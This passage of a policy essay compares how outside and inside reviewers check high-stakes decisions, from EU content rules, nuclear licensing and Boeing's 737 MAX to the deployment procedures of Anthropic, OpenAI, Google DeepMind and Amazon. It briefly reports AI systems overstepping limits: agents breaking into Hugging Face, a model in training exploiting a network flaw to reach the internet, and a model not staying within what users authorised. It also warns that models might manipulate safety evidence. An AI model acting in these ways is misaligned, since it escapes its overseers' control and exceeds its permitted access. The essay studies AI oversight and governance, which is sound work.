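A platform that removes a user's post has also decided a dispute in which it has an interest. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since February 2024, gives the user three protections. Article 17 requires the platform to send her a statement of reasons with the facts it relied on, the law or platform rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how she can challenge the decision. Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified.

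These bodies can't force the platform to comply, but the platform must deal with them in good faith. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the fee if it loses. The European Commission counted more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and the bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of those they closed.

The rules on posts that stay up are the most relevant to AI. If someone reports a post as illegal and the platform leaves it up, the platform must tell her, and she can also use Articles 20 and 21 to appeal against what is in effect an approval. But this depends on her coming across the post and being able to judge it by reading it, whereas nobody can judge how much a model would help with biological weapons just by looking at it.

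In 2020, Meta set up the Oversight Board as an outside reviewer of its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the Board through a trust and has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts, but treats its wider recommendations as advice. Users must first go through Meta's internal appeal, and can then challenge its decision to leave a post up or take it down. In 2022, they sent the Board about 1.3 million appeals, and it published around a dozen rulings, most of them against Meta.

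The Board picks cases that look difficult or important, so its rulings don't show how often Meta is wrong. Meta's own admissions are more informative. Before any ruling, it admitted a mistake in well over half of the cases the Board shortlisted that year. Like Britain's benefits department, Meta had already had a chance to correct its mistakes, but did so only when an outsider was about to review them.

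### Nuclear operators

Nuclear plants are closer to AI, because the people at risk don't take part in the decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each plant on the basis of a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it must withstand. Operators constantly need to change things, and a rule known as 50.59 lets them make some of the changes without asking. As eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out, the operator must get the NRC to amend its licence first if a change alters the plant's technical specifications or would do any of the following:

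1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result
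7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
8. depart from the methods of evaluation in the safety report.

If none of these applies, the operator may go ahead, but it must write down why and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. If one does apply, the NRC announces the operator's request, lets members of the public ask for a hearing and publishes its own reasons, according to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). The operator first decides whether any of them applies, so its decision determines whether the public can use these rights.

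Requiring prior approval for every change at a nuclear plant would be impractical. Operators carry out about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014). A typical reactor accounts for 475 quick screenings and five full evaluations.

One of the larger changes was Southern California Edison's replacement of the steam generators, huge heat exchangers full of thin tubes, at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. Edison concluded that the new design needed no licence amendment apart from some changes to the technical specifications. In January 2012 a tube leaked. The radiation dose to the public was tiny, but after about a year of use, more than 100 tubes had worn badly from rubbing against each other. Edison permanently closed both reactors in 2013.

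NRC inspectors reviewed Edison's evaluation in 2009, when they picked the steam generators as one of 35 items in a routine check, and found nothing wrong. The Inspector General later called this a missed opportunity. NRC experts who reread the file after the shutdown found thinly supported conclusions and changes of method that Edison had not listed, and they could no longer get answers to some of their questions. There was "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right to agree with Edison.

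Elmo Collins, the NRC's former regional administrator, thought a full review would have stopped the project. He told investigators that the generators were "basically unlicensable", according to a news article reposted by Copswiki. Dapas and colleagues defend the rule, arguing that the real cause was a design error that nobody had recognised, so it never entered the 50.59 evaluation, and that a separate rule already required Edison to check the design. They may well be right about the rule, but their argument is not very reassuring for AI. The most worrying property of a new model may also be one that its developer hasn't noticed, and a test for "more than minimal" extra risk covers only the risks that someone thought to include.

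The environmental group Friends of the Earth challenged Edison's decision in June 2012, after the leak, and asked the NRC to make Edison apply for an amendment. NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* dismissed the request as moot in October 2015, more than two years after the plant had closed for good. The NRC still concluded that Edison had been entitled to go ahead without an amendment, though it found one minor violation in Edison's written evaluation. The group had no right to take this further, and the decision would become final after 25 days unless the commissioners chose to review it.

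The NRC also made little use of the operators' reports. Its staff should review updates to plants' safety reports within 90 days, but the Inspector General checked 21 recent updates and found that they had done so for five. Nine took more than a year. Only two of the reviews mentioned the changes operators had made on their own authority.

The NRC now wants operators to decide more for themselves. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would let them use calculated accident risks in these evaluations. A final rule is due around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Under the limits in the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a change could raise a reactor's annual chance of core damage by at most one in two million. The committee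 warns that much would then depend on the quality of the risk model. Outsiders will also have less time when an amendment goes to a hearing, because new rules covered in National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* set strict deadlines for cases announced on or after 3 December 2026.

Decades of operating data make such a calculation possible for a reactor, but AI developers have no comparable data for estimating the chance that a model update leads to a catastrophe.

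### Aircraft makers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but it lets the manufacturer's employees make many of the findings on its behalf. These employees answer to the FAA for this part of their job. The FAA couldn't easily do without them, since it has far fewer engineers than Boeing, and its engineers know less about Boeing's aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and made it about four times as powerful. Some key FAA staff didn't know about these changes. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements, and that as a result the manuals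 and training materials didn't mention MCAS. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep the changes looking small. Congressional investigators found in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. They also obtained a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported possible undue pressure.

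The FAA, the outside authority, missed a second chance to intervene after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency issued a warning to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can move the controls without the pilot. The FAA must check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it lets the company approve a critical new design feature. The FAA also approves each company employee who acts on its behalf, gives these employees FAA advisers to talk to, and can fine a company whose managers interfere with them.

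An expert panel that the Act set up reported in 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation against these employees harder but not impossible, because the company could still affect their pay and layoff rankings.

### Which safeguards carry over to AI

The individual right to appeal transfers least well to AI deployment decisions. Insurance patients and platform users know that a company has refused them something, yet very few patients appeal. A member of the public exposed to a risky model has no refusal to contest. If the law gave people only an individual right of appeal, most wrong approvals would go unchallenged.

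Someone with better information therefore has to start the review. Under a rule like the European one on reported posts, an outside researcher who reports a danger in a model could be entitled to a reasoned answer from the company, and to a second opinion if the company rejects the report. This wouldn't help with internal deployments, which researchers can't see. For those, an outside body would have to choose which decisions to examine, and its inspectors would have to know the subject better than the team that passed San Onofre did.

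The written evaluation carries over almost unchanged, as long as the company completes it before it acts and somebody outside reads it soon afterwards.

A version of the 50.59 test would suit the many small updates that no outside body could approve one by one. A company might go ahead alone unless an update made the model noticeably better at something dangerous, weakened a safeguard, or opened the model to users whom the last assessment didn't cover. But a nuclear operator measures each change against a safety report that the regulator has accepted, whereas an AI company would use its own earlier assessment. An outsider would need to examine that assessment and, because small changes can add up, test the model from time to time.

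The AI industry could adopt aviation's duty to report changes. Developers often keep adjusting a model between testing and release, much as Boeing did with MCAS, so an evaluator who has approved one version needs to hear about the next. Aviation's protection for employees is also worth copying, although Boeing's experience suggests it works poorly while the company controls their pay.

The FAA delegated authority to Boeing and could take some of it back. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and it did not let the company resume, even in part, until 2025. Adding the same safeguard for AI would require a new law. AI developers decide first whether to deploy a model because no law prevents it, so nobody can withdraw that privilege from a company that hides test results. A statute could let developers decide first only while their records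 are honest, and otherwise give the first decision to an agency.

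## Making the first decision inside the company

As long as developers decide first, most deployment decisions go through only the procedure that the company sets for itself. That procedure involves six jobs. Someone, usually the team that built the model, proposes to deploy it. Specialists assess the risk, and someone else looks for flaws in their assessment. An executive decides. Someone else is then told of the decision, and someone may have the power to reopen it.

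The large developers' published policies are clearest about the early steps, such as who tests a model. They are much less clear about who could stop its release once the chief executive has agreed to it.

### Anthropic

The fullest procedure is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that took effect on July 8. It applies to the company's Risk Reports and has four steps:

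1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders as well.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with the plans that depend on it.
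4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Anthropic designed the Trust to choose most of the board's members, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The board and the Trust therefore normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. They also receive the critics' comments, without which they couldn't tell whether anyone inside had disagreed. But the policy doesn't give them a period in which to object, and it doesn't suspend the decision while they read. A board can always overrule its chief executive, but to do so here it might have to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

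The one exception concerns the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are about as dangerous already, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. A check is sensible here because every developer in a race can make the same argument about the others.

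The weak point is deciding when the exception applies. The policy doesn't name anyone to judge whether the argument played a "major role", but it leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. So the officer, one of the two people whose decision might need approval, can probably decide whether it does. Britain's benefits department claimed a similar power over late requests for reconsideration.

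The four steps also don't cover every release. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each new model. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than the ones it has analysed, but the policy doesn't require staff comments on that analysis or a notice to the board.

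Anthropic's main duty for internal deployment comes after the decision to deploy. Once it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models did, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. In its next Risk Report, it must then discuss whether the decision to use the model still seems reasonable given anything learned since. Few companies promise to revisit their own decisions like this, although the same executives approve both the original decision and the reassessment.

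Anthropic also does some review before internal deployment. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on this review, and its system card for Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a 24-hour alignment review before staff began using an early version widely.

The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment for its own model family. Claude may well spot errors that tired staff miss, but it can't count as an independent critic. Anthropic warns in its policy that future models might manipulate the evidence about their safety.

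### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own leaders provides internal challenge and recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In the framework's second version, from April 2025, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board may reverse it.

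The committee can also delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns, as OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments. That power became harder to remove in October 2025. To get the attorneys general of California and Delaware to accept its corporate restructuring, OpenAI promised them that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it.

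On paper, the committee is stronger than Anthropic's Trust, which has to approve only one kind of decision, but OpenAI's public documents are vaguer about when a decision must reach the committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, but OpenAI says only that the review's conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Read literally, this would let a model move to the next stage without either body looking at it, though it may just be loose wording in a blog post.

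OpenAI now wants reviews to start during training. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for what it does) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any such run at the frontier. The company said it was still working towards full safety cases.

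It is less clear who does OpenAI's risk assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts that the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI insists that the team still exists. Where such a team sits in the company matters more than its name, because if its members moved into the groups that build the models, the people assessing a model would answer to the people proposing to release it.

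### Google DeepMind and Amazon

Google DeepMind gives more of the decision to committees. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's dangerous capability levels can launch externally only after a Google governance body finds its safety case adequate. Google has several such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

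Under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from February 2025, senior executives decide whether to launch a model. If the model crosses one of Amazon's capability thresholds, they first review the plan for its safeguards and then the results of testing those safeguards.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance councils | Senior executives |
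| Who challenges the assessment inside | Staff who comment on the draft | Safety Advisory Group | The same councils | The same executives |
| Who else can block | Board and Trust, when comparison with competitors plays a major role; otherwise the board by overruling the executives | The board and its Safety and Security Committee | No separate body named | No separate body named |
| When the overseers hear | Normally after the decision | No fixed time | No fixed time | No fixed time |
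| Internal deployment | Published analysis of the riskiest models, partly afterwards | Safety review beforehand | Large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research | Focus is on public release |

The table compares written policies, and a company with a weak policy may have careful executives. Still, outsiders have little evidence besides these policies of whether anyone properly reviewed a release.

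### When a second look is a second decision

An internal review adds little unless the reviewer can reach a different conclusion from the first decision-maker and affect the outcome.

Employees will find it hard to review a release impartially if their manager wants it to go ahead. Boeing's managers could influence the pay of the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA, and AI companies have the same problem at more senior levels. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, and Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, its Responsible Scaling Officer when it rewrote its policy in October 2024. Such people know the models well, which is a good reason to have them assess a release but not to have them review one. Anthropic's trustees are better placed to review a release because they don't profit from it. Zico Kolter, the professor who chaired OpenAI's safety committee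 when the company restructured, is also better placed, because OpenAI agreed that he would sit on the board of its non-profit foundation but not on the board of the business.

The reviewer also needs time. Anthropic's August Risk Report has nearly 60 pages on one threat, not counting the appendix. A trustee who received it the night before a launch could do little more than trust the summary. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period that might help (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this experiment as a small step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The wait would also give a reviewer two weeks to object, if Anthropic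 gave someone the right to do so.

Anthropic gives its board better access to the record than a company that sends only a recommendation, because it also sends the critics' comments. It shares the complete Risk Report with at least 200 employees, any of whom might notice something missing. Until July 2026, it had promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says it changed this because the company is growing and some of the material is too sensitive to circulate so widely. That is a fair reason, but the change leaves fewer people able to challenge the report.

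Finally, the reviewer needs the power to suspend the decision, which depends partly on technology. OpenAI has built a "control room" that can stop a research system's further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The control is in the computing infrastructure, so it works even if a research team never built its own off switch. The reviewer's power also depends on who may give the order, because if only the research team can, its critics still have to persuade the team to stop.

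### Internal audit

An internal auditor checks whether the company followed its procedure. In banks, auditors usually report to the board so that managers can't suppress their findings. Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) that AI companies should do the same, partly because a board that hears only from executives may get an overly optimistic account of the risks.

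Anthropic has published the results of one such check. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) still lists the places where it fell short during the policy's first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they may have understated what the model could do.
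- In one area, the tests weren't designed to leave the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk. Not many companies would publish such a list, and the third item is the kind of mistake that could make a dangerous model look safe. But Anthropic dealt with several of the problems by loosening the rules. For example, it doubled the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin. The reasons it gave for both changes may be good, but a company that audits itself and writes its own rules can resolve a breach by changing the rule.

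The current policy adds a yearly review by an outside firm, which checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. If the chief executive read every critical comment and still approved a dangerous model, the firm could truthfully report that he had followed the procedures.

### Staff who report problems

Employees are often the only people outside the decision who know about it, especially when the model is for internal use. Under Anthropic's policy, they can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose who receives the report, including at least one executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company found baseless, and must hear promptly about a confirmed breach that creates a serious safety risk. In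 March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

The policy bars Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees in their exit papers with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company.

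OpenAI's framework also lets employees report possible violations. California now requires large developers to give staff who work on the most serious risks an anonymous reporting channel and to update their directors on the reports every quarter. But a right to report a breach doesn't cover every bad decision. An engineer who believes the executives followed every step and still made the wrong decision has no formal way to make them reconsider, unless someone invited her to comment on the draft.

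An engineer with a concern might take it to an outsider. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work inside the company as evaluators, which it calls embedded assessors. One of the four, Apollo Research, disclosed that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responded that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but not an engineer who wants to raise a concern without her employer knowing.

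### The India test

The best-known failure of an internal review predates most of these policies. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In late 2022, months before GPT-4's public launch, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the test had used GPT-4 without the safety board's approval.

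Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company said it had investigated further and found that some small tests had mixed in results from an early version of the model. It acknowledged that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said the board had approved them later.

OpenAI's directors learned of this informally. According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it, an employee stopped one of the independent directors in a hallway and asked whether she knew about it.

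The joint board's power to approve a release had no effect here because nobody brought the release to it. Microsoft could start the test without the board's agreement, and OpenAI's directors received no automatic notice. The board's later approval is weak evidence that the test was safe, because by then people had already used what it was judging. A simple technical rule that servers can run a model for users only after an approval is recorded might have prevented this. A partner company could not then skip the review by accident, and would find it hard to skip on purpose.

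### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the decision followed internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. In November, OpenAI still cited Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

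This is good evidence that concerns from inside a company can stop a valuable release, but weaker evidence for any particular procedure. The public accounts credit the researchers and their tests, and don't show that the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee overruled executives who wanted to go ahead.

The timing also makes the case unusual. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. On September 20, a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited access to the internet, and IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra around the same time. Any executive would have found it hard to approve the release that week. A better test would be a model with similar results in a year without such incidents, when a competitor was about to launch.

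Anthropic's recent decisions come closer to that test. It has paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay of at least six weeks, and that setbacks to launches are costly. He announced the delay 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when investors might have preferred better news. Lotz adds that, by his account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a chief executive can choose caution even when it is costly. But Amodei made the choice himself, so outsiders can learn little from it about what would happen if he wanted to go ahead and his reviewers disagreed.

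California's attorney general takes the opposite view of OpenAI's culture. The state sued the company in November, and the attorney general, citing some 80 incidents, alleged that it puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### When the company can rewrite its own rules

A company that writes its own procedure can also change it, perhaps just when the procedure is about to produce an unwelcome answer. The standard example is Anthropic's policy. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, in February 2026, made that commitment depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain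 situations, such as when it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, though it would also consider pausing in others.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that this broke promises on which people had relied, although he thanks the company for admitting it openly and in advance. In a second post on the new version, thezvi concludes that Anthropic can change the contents whenever it likes, so everything comes down to trust. He calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

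Smaller rule changes can matter just as much. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying the standard for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company argued that the threats in question didn't depend on insiders stealing the model, which may be right. But when a company changes a rule so soon before applying it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it was fixing a mistake or making the rule easier to meet.

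Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and advocated the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post. He points out that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, partly agrees. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it considers honesty about the constraints better than keeping commitments that the company wouldn't follow in practice, but worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

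The reply justifies being able to change the rules, but not changing them without warning or letting the people they restrain control the change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The board therefore doesn't need the Trust's approval even for a change that would remove the Trust's power to block a decision, though the Trust could later use its influence over who sits on the board. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

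California law makes it a little harder for companies to rewrite their safety frameworks. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. But Anthropic keeps the documents it writes for such laws separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking that policy might not be illegal. OpenAI's promise to the attorneys general is probably firmer, because the company can't withdraw it just by publishing a new version of its Preparedness Framework.

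A company could meet much of the objection by itself. It could announce changes a month or two before they take effect, and judge any model already in testing by the old rules unless the new ones are stricter. It could also require the consent of a body like the Trust before reducing that body's powers. If a real emergency left no time for notice, the company could treat the rule change as part of the deployment decision and send both to the same reviewers before the release.

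## Writing the reasons for a deployment decision

A company can change its explanation for releasing a model after the fact, just as it can change its rules. If an outsider shows that the stated reasons were wrong, the company may say it had other reasons all along, and nobody can check whether it did. Writing and dating the reasons before the release prevents the company from making that claim. The written reasons set out the evidence, the test the company applied and why the decision follows from them.

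### What reasons are for

Writing down the reasons for a decision affects the writer before anyone else reads them. American judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't justify on paper the result they voted for. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this effect and found that people thought more carefully when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they didn't know. People who had to explain a choice they had already made, as an executive does when writing the reasons after a launch, mostly looked for ways to defend it.

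Reasons also give a reviewer something specific to test. If a company's reasons rely on a filter that blocks requests about pathogens, the reviewer can try to get past it.

A company can't easily drop a reason after giving it. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. If a company releases one model because outsiders couldn't break its filter, it will have trouble explaining the release of a next model whose filter they can break.

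### Chenery and State Farm

US courts judge a government agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers convert shares they bought during its reorganisation into shares in the new company. The Commission relied on earlier court rulings about managers' duties, but the Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the refusal. The Commission's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganisations also justified the refusal. The Commission had not given that reason in its order, so the court sent the case back.

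The Commission then reached the same result, this time relying on its experience, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1947. An agency can therefore decide the same way twice under the rule, but its officials must adopt the new reason themselves instead of leaving their lawyers to supply one in court.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) established what the reasons must address. In 1977 the US government had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to fit belts in about 99% of cars, mostly of a kind that owners could detach. In 1981 the road safety agency cancelled the whole requirement because it doubted that people would leave the belts attached. It hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. An agency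 fails this test if it does any of the following:

- relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider
- ignores an important aspect of the problem
- gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence
- reaches a result too implausible for expertise or a difference of opinion to explain.

An agency can make a poor choice and still pass the test if it explains the choice well, because judges don't ask what they would have decided themselves.

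Neither rule binds a private AI developer, because both govern how courts review agencies. If someone sues, the company can usually defend itself with arguments that nobody had thought of at the time of the release. A statute, a contract with an outside evaluator or the company's own policy could adopt both rules, though. The company could then still use new evidence to support a release, but only by making a new, dated decision based on it.

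### What a reviewable decision contains

Besides the names of the people who made it, a decision needs nine things before anyone else can review it properly:

1. **The exact model and use.** This means the version, its safeguards, who may use it and for what. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, are one model with two levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so approval of "the model" would be ambiguous.
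2. **The test applied.** The decision should quote the threshold in the wording that was in force that day.
3. **The evidence and its limits.** Limits include what the tests didn't measure and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.
4. **The safeguards relied on**, with evidence that they work in this particular deployment.
5. **The alternatives rejected**, such as a delay or a smaller release. The road safety agency lost because it had skipped this step.
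6. **Dissent.** The decision should give the best objection from someone who saw the evidence, and the answer to it.
7. **Conditions** that must remain true while the model is in use.
8. **What would reopen the decision.**
9. **Each redaction and its ground**, along with the part that the missing material plays in the argument.

A recent change at Anthropic shows why the wording of the test matters. One of its thresholds for biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" certain attackers, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic believes its models may significantly help such attackers but do not meet the new threshold. A reader told only that the model was below the threshold wouldn't know that it might have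 been above the old one.

### How existing documents compare

Developers already publish much of this material but spread it over several documents. The table compares the system cards Anthropic publishes with new models, Anthropic's Risk Reports, and the model report under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

| | System card | Risk Report | EU model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model and use | Yes | All public models and the riskiest internal ones | Yes |
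| Test applied | Partly | Yes | Yes, with safety margins |
| Evidence and limits | Yes | Yes | Yes, with samples from the tests |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternatives rejected | Sometimes | Not required | Not required |
| Dissent | Seldom | Not required | Not required |
| Conditions | Partly | Anthropic keeps to the safeguards described or reports changes | Partly |
| What would reopen it | Seldom | Plans for monitoring | Yes |
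| Redactions | No general rule | Anthropic discloses each one | The regulator sees nearly everything |

System cards are strongest on evidence, but they sometimes also explain a decision, as when Anthropic gave its reason for not making Mythos Preview generally available. Other cards rely on an earlier assessment. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable model. This is an efficient way to assess a weaker model, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

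Companies also edit these documents after the release. Alignment risk was "low" in the summary of the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but "very low" in the detailed section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on June 25 and recorded the change in a log at the front. The log matters more than the error because reviewers need the original wording to hold a company to its original reasons. The same problem arose with Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published one review of a section as it had received it and another that anticipated Anthropic's revisions.

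Risk Reports come closer to giving real reasons. Under its policy, Anthropic must identify the threats it considered, assess the risk left after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. In the 186-page report from August 2026, Anthropic finds that the benefits of deployment outweigh the risks it identified, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledges weak evidence in a passage quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), where it has less confidence than before in its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements.

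The most useful part of the August report is a correction to the February one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. The Next Web reports that this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Staff later read the 62 most worrying conversations that neither Anthropic's own teams nor deliberate testing could explain, and found no clear misuse. But the February report did not account for these platforms, so Anthropic revised its rating of the risk as of February from very low to low.

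The February reasons had ignored an important aspect of the problem, in the terms of *State Farm*. Outsiders could hardly have noticed, since they didn't know the platforms lacked filters. If the report had listed every way people reach the models and the safeguards on each, the gap would have been much easier to find, perhaps even for the person writing the list.

The August report may have a large gap in its coverage of offensive hacking. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the report has no chapter on the subject and no formal rating. Anthropic's policy doesn't require one, and its system cards do cover hacking tests. But readers have to piece together for themselves whether the hacking risk is acceptable.

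Risk Reports don't accompany each new model, so they also come at the wrong time for an appeal against a particular release. The August report came out on August 14 and described the situation as of July 15. Fable 5.1 was released on September 1, so anyone who wanted to challenge that release had its system card and a Risk Report about earlier models.

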